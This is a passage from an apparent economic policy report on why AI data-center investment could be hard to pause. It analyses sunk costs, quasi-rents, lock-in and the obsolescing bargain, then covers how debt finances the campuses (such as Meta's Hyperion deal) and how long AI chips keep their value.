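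Economists and biologists also call the error the "Concorde fallacy", after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962. According to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), its cost rose from an estimated £70 million to over £1.3 billion, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. But the British government had reasons to continue besides the money already spent. A new Labour government decided to withdraw in 1964, then discovered that the agreement was an international treaty. *A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) recounts the argument at the time that penalties would probably make cancelling more expensive than continuing. A minister confirmed in Parliament in 1973 that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973). According to FlightGlobal, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had insisted on a ban on cancellation because he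 did not trust the French to keep going.

Jobs mattered too. In 1969 the technology minister, Tony Benn, reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were working on Concorde, half of them in Bristol, where he was a member of Parliament. The jobs were a political interest and the penalties were committed spending, which is a cost still to come, so neither was a sunk cost. A penalty would only have moved money from one treasury to the other, so the treaty could make continuing sensible for Britain even if the project was a waste for the two countries together. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes the case as typical of large organizations, where politicians and officials keep a project going because it suits them. National pride may have made it harder to judge Concorde coolly, as the Guardian feared at the time, but the jobs and penalties gave the government reasons to continue that did not depend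 on a fallacy.

### When continuing is the right choice

Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build. Over its life it will earn $12 million above its running costs, and its owner could resell it right after construction for $2 million. (The example ignores interest.) If a government bans such plants before construction, the owner loses only the profit he expected. If it bans them the day after the plant opens, he loses everything the plant would have earned, less what he gets by selling it:

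Ban before construction: $12 million − $10 million = $2 million

Ban the day after: $12 million − $2 million = $10 million

The ban has become five times as costly to him, although the plant is exactly what he planned and nobody has reasoned badly. The $10 million he now stands to lose is called the plant's quasi-rent. Alfred Marshall coined the term in the nineteenth century for income from machines that, like the rent of land, continues whether or not it repays what the owner spent. Later economists subtracted the resale value, to isolate what the owner would lose by giving up the present use:

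Quasi-rent = future revenue − future running costs − resale value

For an unfinished plant, one also subtracts the cost of finishing it. If the owner has spent $6 million, needs another $4 million to finish a plant that would then be worth $12 million to him, and could sell the half-built plant for $1 million, stopping would cost him $12 million − $4 million − $1 million = $7 million. The loss from stopping grows throughout construction because the remaining cost falls.

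Society's calculation also changes once the plant is built. Suppose the plant harms other people, through pollution or a risk of accidents, for example, and that its earnings and resale value measure its worth to society. Before construction, society should allow the plant only if the harm is below $2 million, because the benefit still has to cover the cost of building. Afterwards, it should close the plant only if the harm exceeds $10 million, because the construction cost can't be recovered. If the harm is $5 million, society should refuse permission for the plant but keep it running if it already exists. A legislator who votes against a data center this year and against closing it next year may therefore be consistent.

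If the ban also covers every possible buyer, the resale value might drop to zero and the loss rise to $12 million. But quasi-rents shrink as the plant ages. If it earns its $12 million evenly over six years, $6 million is left after three. If its resale value is $1 million by then, closing it would cost the owner $5 million. Once the plant wears out, the owner must decide whether to spend another $10 million, and a ban on the replacement would again cost him only $2 million. Owners face that decision much sooner for chips than for the buildings around them.

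By the same arithmetic, an owner gains by building quickly. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to start new plants before opponents noticed, because by the time they protested "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". His reasoning can be rational, although Arkes and Blumer call it irrational, because building a plant raises the amount of harm that would justify closing it. The report later uses the history of nuclear construction to test his forecast that nobody would stop a plant so far along.

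David Collingridge described the resulting difficulty for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, they could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and the same plant illustrates it. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be zero or $8 million, and nobody can tell which until the plant is running. If it turns out to be zero, society gains $2 million. If it turns out to be $8 million, society loses $6 million on the whole project, but it still shouldn't close the plant, because $8 million is less than the quasi-rent of $10 million. On average, building the plant loses $2 million:

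½ × $2 million + ½ × (−$6 million) = −$2 million

Waiting for evidence would not help, because neither result would justify closure. Collingridge therefore recommended technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, such as those that come in small units or can be built quickly. Data centers only partly meet that standard. Their chips wear out quickly and can be used for other work, but developers build the centers in units that cost billions of dollars.

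### When past spending is worth considering

In the plant example, past spending affects the decision only through what it built. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people can also have good reasons to consider the spending itself. One reason is that it can provide information about the chance of success. If a crew knows that a pipe lies under one of ten equally likely spots, the first hole has a one in ten chance of finding it. After five empty holes, the next has a one in five chance, so the failed digging gives the crew a reason to continue. Past failure can also be a reason to stop, if the project should have worked by now. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reproduces a passage in which McAfee and his co-authors say that past investment is irrelevant to the chance of success only in the special case where that chance never changes as the work goes on.

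Limited money and time can also make past spending bind a later decision. A company that has spent most of its cash on one data center may be unable to start a better project, which leaves finishing as its best affordable option. Reputation can have the same effect, because suppliers avoid a customer who abandons projects halfway, and investors avoid a government that licenses a plant one year and closes it the next. *Mnemonomics* (2011) adds poor memory as a reason, since managers who have forgotten why they began a project can take the sum they spent as a sign of how promising it once looked.

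These arguments make it hard for an outsider to identify the sunk-cost fallacy. An AI company that doubles its spending after a disappointing model may be committing it, or may have learned something from the failure. But none of these arguments makes continuing right in every case. A government worried about its reputation with investors could compensate the owners and still close the plant.

### How owners defend what they have built

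A quasi-rent also gives its owner a reason to get involved in politics. The owner would pay up to $10 million to save the finished plant, compared with $2 million before construction. A lobbying campaign that would lower the chance of closure by 20 percentage points is therefore worth up to $2 million to the owner of the finished plant, but up to $400,000 to someone who has only planned one. These amounts don't depend on how the plant affects anyone else, so the owner might spend just as much to defend a plant that does $15 million of harm to others.

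These figures are upper limits, and actual spending is usually far lower. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder pointed out in 2003 that American companies give little to politicians compared with what government decisions are worth to them. One reason is that when many firms own plants, each benefits from a campaign even if it did not help fund it, so each would rather let others pay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes overcome this problem more easily than large groups with small ones. Five hyperscalers account for most AI capital spending, so they are well placed to organize. The people who might gain from a pause are far more numerous, and most would gain too little, or too uncertainly, to spend much effort on it.

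Construction also creates allies for a project's owners. The political scientist Paul Pierson showed how government programs create their own supporters in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), which compared Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social spending. Both achieved much less than they wanted because large groups of beneficiaries organized to defend the programs. Thatcher could still cut Britain's earnings-related state pension severely because it was only a few years old and few people yet lived on it, whereas American Social Security had tens of millions of recipients. If data centers follow the same pattern, how easily one can be closed depends more on how many people and public budgets rely on it than on how much it cost. A new site should then be easier to close than one that has funded a town's schools for ten years.

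### Path dependence and technological momentum

According to the theory of path dependence, small early events can determine which technology a society ends up using. In a 1989 paper, the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined customers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half of them prefer A by $10, the other half prefer B by $10, and each sale of a technology makes it worth $1 more to later customers. If A happens to get more than ten sales ahead, even those who prefer B will choose A, and B will never sell again, even if it would have been the better technology in the long run.

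The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it survived because typists trained on it and offices then bought machines to suit the typists. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in 1990, finding little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster. The best-known test in Dvorak's favor had links to the keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak.

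Even if David was right about keyboards, this kind of path dependence is a weak argument that a pause in AI would be difficult. It concerns which of several technologies people use, such as which keyboard layout they type on. It could explain why AI companies find it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips or large language models to something else, but it isn't evidence about whether they could build less of what they already use.

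Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended the idea from markets to government, which brings it closer to the politics of a pause. Unruh argued that industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels, despite the known damage and alternatives that seemed affordable, because machines and institutions had grown up together and reinforced one another. Cars needed roads, and American producers of cement, rubber and paving brick joined motorists' clubs in lobbying for them. New roads made cars more useful, which raised sales and gave the lobby more members. Universities set up highway engineering departments, which trained people to build more roads. Companies also financed nearly 90 percent of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash, so profits from established technologies mostly went back into those technologies.

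Lock-in can therefore outlast the equipment. An AI chip may be obsolete in five years, but the power line, the tax agreement, the trained technicians and the officials who work with the company will still be there when the owner wants to replace it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, suspects that data centers will follow the path of the car, which many people in central Europe hated until governments rebuilt the surroundings to suit it. Kayser-Bril's view implies that governments that value AI for surveillance might rescue the data centers even if consumers never pay for them, but the article offers no evidence that any government plans to do so. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, worry more narrowly that growing demand from AI could keep fossil-fuel power plants in use. Data centers would then strengthen carbon lock-in as well as any lock-in of their own.

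The historian Thomas Hughes called a similar process "momentum" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of early electricity systems. Manufacturers had invested in factories, engineers in their training and universities in research, and all of them wanted the system to keep growing. An earlier study by Hughes shows how momentum can lead a company into new products. During the First World War, the German chemical firm BASF became expert in making nitrogen compounds at high pressure. When wartime demand ended, its engineers and equipment were underused, so it looked for other products it could make with the same methods. One was gasoline made from coal. This cost so much more than ordinary gasoline that in 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had become part of, sought a guaranteed price from the Nazi government. Such momentum could survive a ban on one use of an asset, because the owner would look for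 another use.

A weakness of these theories is that almost any technology that has lasted looks locked in afterwards. They describe forces that favor continuation, but not how strong an opposing force must be to overcome them. Unruh describes lock-in as persistent but not permanent, and argues in a follow-up paper (Unruh 2002) that escaping it may take a shock from outside the system.

### Why sunk capital can weaken its owner

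Raymond Vernon reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can demand low taxes, because it can go to another country. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. In Chile, for instance, American companies had invested heavily in copper mines. The government took a growing share of the profits, bought majority stakes in the late 1960s, and nationalized the mines in 1971.

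The plant example shows that lobbying and the obsolescing bargain both arise from the quasi-rent. Before construction, any new tax totaling more than $2 million would make the owner give up the project. Once the plant is built, the government could take nearly $10 million and he would still keep it running, because selling it would bring him only $2 million. The quasi-rent is both the most he would spend to protect the plant and the most the state could take without driving him out.

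This implies that governments may find existing AI data centers easier to tax, inspect and regulate than planned ones. If inspections and a cap on training runs cost an owner less than the quasi-rent, the owner does better by complying than by leaving. But an order to shut down takes the whole quasi-rent and leaves the owner no reason to cooperate. It also ends the government's revenue from the data center, so a government that taxes data centers has its own reason to keep them open.

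Vernon was writing about foreign companies, and American technology firms are in a stronger position at home. They employ voters and contribute to campaigns, and the Constitution entitles owners to compensation if the government takes their property, though often not if a rule merely lowers its value. They also have leverage because most of the projected $10.3 trillion is unspent, so a state that treats existing sites harshly may lose future ones. Stephen Kobrin's research in the 1980s found that the bargain did not deteriorate for manufacturers with fast-changing technology, because host countries continued to need what they would bring next. AI companies are in a similar position while the boom lasts. If they stopped expanding, they would lose this leverage over how governments treat the sites they had already built.

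### How to tell the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | What makes a project hard to stop | What would weaken the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost fallacy | The amount already spent | New leaders who did not make the original decision |
| Rational continuation | The quasi-rent, compared with the harm | Aging equipment, falling demand, other uses for the assets |
| Political lock-in | Quasi-rents and jobs held by influential groups | Compensation for the losers, or a stronger opposing group |
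| Obsolescing bargain | Little, once the assets cannot move | – (promises of further investment strengthen the owner) |

The sum spent and the quasi-rent usually rise together during construction, so the most informative cases are those in which they diverge. If demand collapses after most of the money has been spent, the quasi-rent may be close to zero even though the sum spent is as large as ever. Owners who commit the sunk cost fallacy would continue the project, whereas owners who calculate soundly and bear the costs themselves would abandon it, even if it were nearly finished. If such projects continue only where taxpayers or electricity customers cover the losses, political influence is the likelier explanation.

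Guenzel's results suggest that a new chief executive or government should be more willing to stop a project if its predecessor was committing the sunk-cost fallacy. If the predecessor's calculation was sound, the successor should reach the same answer, and a change of leadership would not remove the lobby. Fair compensation should end most resistance from owners who want to protect their quasi-rents, but not from workers and towns that receive none of it.

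Some resistance to a pause may have nothing to do with money already spent. A company that expects AI to be enormously profitable would oppose a pause even before buying any chips. One can check this by comparing companies with similar prospects but different amounts of capital at risk, such as a cloud company with many data centers and a chip designer with few. If both oppose a pause equally, expected profits explain more of their opposition than past spending does.

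If owners are defending quasi-rents, those with finished data centers should fight a pause much harder if it shuts the centers down than if it caps training or halts construction.

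## Who loses if data centers built on debt stop earning?

When a data center stops earning, its owner may lose very little. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, investment funds own 80 percent of the venture and bondholders supplied about 90 percent of the money, but Meta has promised to cover most of their potential losses. Lenders have much less protection when the tenant is weaker or the building is unfinished. A pause would therefore cause the largest losses for a few technology companies and the lenders to half-built projects. Many savers also hold AI debt through pensions and insurance policies, but most have little at stake.

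### Why the companies began to borrow

The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mainly out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping. Their combined capital spending was only about $97 billion in 2020, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. That spending is now outgrowing the cash from their operations, so they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to cover the difference.

They also borrow in ways that keep the debt off their own books. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta, through its rent, is paying at least one percentage point more in interest on Hyperion's debt than it would have paid on its own bonds. That adds more than $5 billion to Meta's costs over the life of the debt. In return, Meta protects its credit rating, and investors can keep valuing it like a software company.

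In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers for the hyperscalers between 2025 and 2028, with about $1.5 trillion coming from outside the companies. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the forecast included $1.15 trillion of debt: $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securitized loans. The corporate bond figure now looks much too low. In the debt-market newsletter *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, High Yield Harry counted $75 billion of bonds from large technology companies in September and October 2025 alone.

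### From corporate bonds to loans against chips

A corporate bond is the simplest of these debts. Its buyer has a claim on the whole company, so Instagram's advertising income would still pay Meta's bondholders if every AI data center closed. Insurers, pension funds and bond funds hold most such bonds. They would lose money only if a pause damaged a company badly enough to threaten repayment, which is much more likely at Oracle than at Microsoft. In February 2026 Moody's rated Microsoft at its highest grade and Oracle two steps above "junk" with a negative outlook.

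Under a lease, a developer borrows to construct the building and a hyperscaler pays rent. The landlords are often property trusts or infrastructure funds, which typically borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost. If a landlord has borrowed 75 percent and the building loses more than a quarter of its value, the landlord's stake is gone and the lender starts to lose money. Both then depend on the rent to recover what they put in. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes leases of 15 to 20 years as common, but adds that several tenants withdrew from major leases in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings.

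In a joint venture, the hyperscaler keeps part of the ownership and sells the rest to investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*, reported that the investment firm BlackRock would own 80 percent of the project. Such investors usually borrow through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The SPV's lenders can take its assets, but they can claim from the tenant only what it owes under the lease and any guarantee. High Yield Harry estimates that Oracle, Meta, xAI and the chip-rental company CoreWeave had placed $120 billion of AI debt in SPVs by early 2026. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary rating to $14 billion of SPV debt for a Michigan campus of almost 1 GW, with Oracle as tenant and guarantor.

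Private credit funds supply much of this money. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) describes how a bank or private credit fund usually lends the money for construction, and bond investors repay that loan once the site is finished and earning rent. JPMorgan and MUFG led $38 billion of bank loans for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle will use. The loans last four years and can run for two more. If a law stopped construction, bond investors would have no finished campus to buy into, and the banks would be left with loans against unfinished sites.

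Lenders can also turn their loans into securities and sell them. A home mortgage security usually combines thousands of loans, so a single default does little harm. A data center security may depend on one building and one tenant, which gives its buyers far less diversification. Van Nieuwerburgh also cites early evidence that lenders are making data center loans in order to sell them, which gives the lenders less reason to check borrowers carefully.

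The riskiest loans use the chips as security. In xAI's $20 billion deal, a special-purpose vehicle borrowed $12.5 billion at about 12 percent interest to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI for five years. Nvidia put in $2 billion of the equity, so it has money at risk in a customer's purchase of its own product. CoreWeave borrows against both its chips and its customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *CoreWeave* that one of the company's loans covers 90 percent of the value of contracts reportedly signed by Microsoft, but only 75 percent for those reportedly signed by OpenAI. The customers owe payment only if CoreWeave delivers. If a law stopped it from delivering, the lenders could lose the contract income at the same time as the chips lost resale value.

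Nobody outside these deals can say how much of this debt each group ultimately holds. Van Nieuwerburgh said in a talk that little is known about who bears the risk. If the debt ends up with pension funds and insurers, ordinary households are exposed, and if it stays in private credit funds, the losses fall on wealthier ones. But pension funds and insurers are among the largest investors in private credit, so ordinary households would be exposed in that case too.

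### How the Hyperion deal works

Hyperion is a data center campus of about 2 GW in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta started building it alone, then moved it into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent and Meta kept 20 percent. The funds put in about $2.5 billion of equity and borrowed $27.3 billion at 6.58 percent interest through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor.

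A Wall Street Journal passage quoted by the blog DSHR (2025) describes Beignet as the holding company for Blue Owl's 80 percent of the joint venture, though many accounts use the name for the venture itself. The distinction matters to bondholders because their borrower, Beignet, owns a share of the project, while a separate company, Laidley, owns the campus. High Yield Harry, working from incomplete documents, thinks the bondholders are like shareholders in some respects and have no direct claim on Meta's other assets.

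The debt pays for buildings, power and cooling, but not for chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, buildings and power equipment for 2 GW would cost $26 billion, close to what Beignet borrowed. The computing equipment would cost another $56 billion, which Meta has to fund separately. By the time the campus is full, Meta could have invested twice as much in it as the bondholders.

Meta will rent the campus for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion in total, and can then renew the lease up to four times, for four years each time. If it always renews, the last lease ends in 2049, when the bonds mature. Investors would not normally lend $27 billion for 20 years against a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed sum when Meta leaves. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion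 AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

The agreed sum starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Meta described its payment as capped, which might suggest that bondholders could still be left short. But the company's annual report, as quoted in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) by Moody's, sets the maximum at the whole shortfall:

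Meta's payment = agreed sum − value of the campus when Meta leaves

The yearly schedule is private, so the following figures for 2033 are only an illustration. If Beignet pays interest alone until 2029 and then repays the debt in equal yearly amounts, it will still owe about $24 billion in 2033. Suppose the agreed sum has fallen to $26 billion by then:

| If Meta leaves in 2033 and the campus is worth | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Left for the other investors |
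|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $6 billion | $24 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $16 billion | $24 billion | $2 billion |
| $2 billion | $24 billion | $24 billion | $2 billion |

The bondholders get the same amount in every case. Meta's right to leave is valuable if only Meta has lost interest in the campus, because another company would pay well for it. The right is worth very little if a law keeps every possible buyer from using the campus.

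The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, and the bonds last for 20 years. This leaves no obvious gap, because if Meta renews its lease in 2045, it owes rent until the bonds mature.

Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability because it says it is not reasonably certain to renew the leases and not likely to have to pay on the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that it must do one or the other. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor accepted the treatment of the debt but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgments. According to IFR, S&P excludes the guarantee when it measures Meta's debt, while Moody's says it may adjust its own figure. Some shareholders may therefore not realize how much a pause could cost Meta.

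### What a pause would do to Hyperion

If a law halted construction in 2027, the building contractors would lose first. Kilpatrick's *The Unique Schedule Risk of Government Action in Data Center Construction*, written by construction lawyers, explains that the standard force majeure clause, which covers events beyond anyone's control, gives contractors more time but no money. They would have to pay for idle crews and equipment unless they had negotiated a separate clause on changes in the law.

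If construction stopped, Beignet would still owe its bondholders about $1.8 billion of interest a year. It invested the borrowed money in US Treasury securities that mature as construction bills fall due, so it would still have much of the cash if the halt came early. If the halt came later, Beignet would have spent more of the money on an unfinished campus.

Meta's rent starts on June 1, 2029. According to High Yield Harry's summary of S&P's analysis, Meta cannot cancel the leases during construction and must pay full rent even if the campus is late. *Study*, by the blogger findvalue23, adds that Meta would later get credits for rent paid during a delay. If those terms also cover a government ban, Meta would pay roughly $3 billion a year for a campus it could not use. Meta must also pay construction costs above 105 percent of the budget, unless force majeure caused them.

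It is uncertain whether a ban would excuse Meta from paying rent, because the full leases are private. Lawyers' descriptions of similar contracts suggest that Meta would struggle to avoid paying. Clifford Chance says that lenders want the tenant to have no right to end the lease, or at most a right to end part of it after prolonged force majeure. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) notes that New York courts excuse a party only if its contract specifically lists the event that prevented it from performing. Even when the event is listed, many contracts extend deadlines but still require rent and debt payments.

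An excuse under one contract also does not apply to the others. Suppose the venture were excused from delivering the campus, and Meta from paying rent, but Beignet still had to pay its bondholders. Beignet would then bear the loss, and its investors would have only the remaining cash and the unfinished campus. S&P's A+ rating, one step below Meta's own, suggests the agency saw few ways for Meta to stop paying. The rating is weak evidence about a national ban, because S&P may never have considered one.

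A cap on large training runs would affect the debt much less. Meta could run existing models on the campus, and it would owe the rent even if it didn't. Meta would therefore bear the cost of any capacity it no longer needed, and the bondholders would see little effect before 2033.

In the worst case, a ban prevents the campus from being used for AI from the day it opens. On the illustrative figures above, Meta would owe $12.3 billion in rent over four years and then up to $26 billion under the guarantee. The total of about $38 billion is roughly a quarter of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Meta could probably pay that, though a nationwide ban would also affect its other data centers in the same years.

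Electricity customers in Louisiana might also lose. The utility Entergy is building three gas plants, originally estimated to cost $3.2 billion, for Hyperion under a 15-year contract with Laidley. In *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, filed on behalf of two groups that had opposed the project, Miller (2026) asked the state's regulators to examine the contract. She argues that other customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta leaves after four years. Laidley would still owe Entergy under the contract, but it might have no money without Meta's rent. Miller says that Meta guaranteed Laidley's electricity payments when it was Laidley's parent company, and she questions whether the guarantee still protects customers. Entergy says that minimum charges and termination payments cover the risk.

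### Lenders with less protection

According to High Yield Harry, Oracle pays no rent on the Abilene campus in Texas until the buildings and utilities are ready. If construction stopped under those terms, the developers and their lenders would bear the loss, whereas under Hyperion's terms Meta would probably bear much of it. Clifford Chance places the weakest deals in a high-yield group, in which the hyperscaler provides no support, provides limited support, or starts providing it only when rent begins. Bondholders in those deals carry the construction risk themselves.

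Once a campus is open, the greater danger is that a tenant's own customer stops paying. Oracle had signed data center leases worth $248 billion by late 2025, most lasting 15 to 19 years. Its largest customer is OpenAI, which has agreed to pay it $300 billion over only five years. If a ban on deployment cut off OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI might stop paying Oracle, but Oracle would still owe its landlords. Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses. If the company could not absorb them, its bondholders and the landlords' lenders would be next. Under a training cap, OpenAI might still earn enough from existing models to keep paying.

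### Counting the commitments once

According to Moody's, the five hyperscalers' lease commitments more than doubled in a year, to $969 billion at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was off their balance sheets, for leases that had not yet begun. This off-balance-sheet amount was larger than all the debt Moody's attributed to the companies at the time, which works out to about $590 billion.

A newer, broader count by Bloomberg had found far more by late October 2026, with over $3 trillion of committed spending at the same five companies, The Next Web reported. It covers equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Anthropic disclosed another $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune described in November.

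These sums overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the total:

| Commitment | Amount | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, all commitments, October 2026 | over $3 trillion | Includes their leases |
| Five hyperscalers, leases, end of 2025 | $969 billion | Largely part of the $3 trillion |
| Oracle, data center leases, late 2025 | $248 billion | Part of the $969 billion |
| Anthropic, all commitments, November 2026 | $895 billion | Partly payments to hyperscalers, which use them to cover their own commitments |
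| OpenAI to Oracle, over five years | $300 billion | Helps pay Oracle's leases |
| Beignet's bonds | $27.3 billion | Meta's rent repays them |

The totals also leave out some possible payments. For Hyperion, Moody's counts only the first four years of rent, $12.3 billion. Meta would pay about $61 billion if it stayed for 20 years at the same rent, and it might owe billions under the guarantee if it left early. A full count should include either the 20 years of rent or the guarantee payment, but not both.

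Even $3 trillion is only about 30 percent of the projected $10.3 trillion, and part of it is for other countries or purposes. Companies could therefore drop most of the projected spending without breaking a contract.

Leases that have not begun are the hardest of the existing commitments to assess. Many are for unfinished buildings. If construction halted and a landlord could not deliver a building, the tenant might owe nothing, or might owe rent anyway, as Meta reportedly would for a late campus. Contract clauses that few outsiders have read would determine how much of the loss on $662 billion of leases falls on the hyperscalers and how much on the landlords and their lenders.

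### Would lenders resist a pause?

Debt gives people with no other stake in AI a reason to care whether data centers keep earning. A retired teacher may own part of a data center campus through a pension fund, and an insurer may rely on rent from the campus to pay claims. If enough of them stood to lose, even legislators with no technology companies in their districts might hesitate to vote for a pause in AI development, or demand help for the lenders.

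Most of these people would lose too little to campaign about it. PIMCO, a bond manager, bought about $18 billion of the Beignet bonds, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation. That is two-thirds of the issue, but less than 1 percent of the more than $2 trillion PIMCO manages. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) reported that BlackRock, which is even larger, bought over $3 billion. Both firms' clients hold many other bonds, and few of these clients are likely to know they own Beignet bonds.

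Guarantees further weaken lenders' motives to fight a pause. In the 2033 example, the bondholders receive $24 billion whether the campus is worth $20 billion or $2 billion, so they have little reason to spend money fighting one as long as Meta can pay. Meta, as the guarantor, still has a strong reason to fight it. Better protection for lenders therefore leaves more of the incentive to lobby with the technology company, which was already involved.

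Fund managers have stronger motives than the savers they represent, because they earn fees on the money they manage and a halt to construction would deprive them of new deals. MTS says Blue Owl has used Hyperion as its main example when raising money in 2026. A few firms of this kind can organize much more easily than millions of pension savers, for the reasons Olson gave.

Lenders might welcome some kinds of pause. A Beignet bondholder earns 6.58 percent however profitable AI becomes, but can lose money if companies build so many data centers that rents collapse. A halt to new construction would reduce that risk, though the bondholder would object to a ban on using finished campuses. Banks with loans on unfinished campuses are probably the creditors most likely to fight a construction halt, because they expect to be repaid when the campuses are completed.

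Bond buyers are already slowing some of the building. In *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing*, the trade magazine Capacity reported that Meta's special-purpose vehicles had to pay visibly higher interest. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* described large concessions that CleanSpark, a developer with a lower credit rating, made in September 2026 to finance a data center for Meta. These investors want to be repaid and may have no view on AI safety, but their demands show that creditors do not always push for more construction.

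The risk to the financial system could still make a government cautious. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the danger to financial stability moderate in January 2026, but it was assessing a boom in which nobody had ordered data centers to close. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the Federal Reserve needs much better data on who has borrowed, who has lent and how losses would spread. Without such data, officials could not tell in advance which lenders a sudden ban on using data centers would endanger, so they might prefer a pause that took effect gradually.

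## How much value would a pause strand, and for how long?

Closing a 200 MW campus on the day it opened would strand up to $8.2 billion. Closing it five years later would strand about $2.1 billion, because by then the owner would have written off the chips. (An asset is stranded when it loses most of its value before the end of its planned life because rules, markets or technology change.) The industry-wide total doesn't shrink this way during a boom, because companies buy new chips faster than the old ones lose value. But several kinds of pause would leave existing campuses running, and a halt to construction could make them worth more.

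### How long a chip is worth keeping

Computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of a campus, so the size of the loss depends mostly on how long chips last. In their accounts, companies spread an asset's cost over its useful life, the period they expect to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over a four-year life and $5,000 a year over eight years. An asset's book value is its cost minus the depreciation charged so far.

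The hyperscalers have lengthened these lives in recent years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that they commonly gave servers three or four years and now give them five or six. In early 2025, however, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. In the same reporting season, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported another extension in July, alongside a 70 percent rise in Microsoft's quarterly capital spending.

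Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks a useful life of two or three years is more realistic. He estimates that the large cloud companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' experience supports four to six years, the National Law Review reports. Cooper is not persuaded by Burry either. Companies replace equipment on different schedules, so they can honestly assign different useful lives to the same server, and a company that picks too long a life has to explain a loss later. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million when it retired equipment early.

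Fortune (2026) reported an argument similar to Burry's from the investment strategist Chris Brightman, who puts the life of AI hardware at about three years. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. That test is sensible for someone deciding whether to buy a chip, but a pause would destroy the chip's quasi-rent, which can last as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run.

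By that standard, chips have lasted well. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collected rental prices and failure records. At one American research center, technicians replaced fewer than 1 percent of the GPUs each year. Google ran its P100 chips for nine years after their launch. Nvidia's A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and still rents for $1.02 to $1.58, while power and space for it cost about $0.40. Tom's Hardware reported in *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* that CoreWeave has rented out A100s on a contract that runs into 2029.

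The newer H100 has fared worse. It rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023, and by December 2025 the rate had fallen by about 70 percent, close to the bottom of the market. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), interpreted the drop as a sign of weak demand for older chips. But one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, and the price for immediate use was $2.75 in September 2026.

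These prices come from a shortage, so they are a limited guide to the future. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* points out that older chips would rent for much less if AI coding tools had not taken off in 2026, and nobody knows whether another use of that size will follow. Lenders are cautious for similar reasons. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a $500 billion plan to finance chips with loans secured on the chips themselves, much as airlines finance aircraft. Nvidia says its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade, and it proposed to guarantee no more than 25 percent of their residual value in some deals. According to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), some banks and investors want stronger guarantees or contracts with creditworthy customers.

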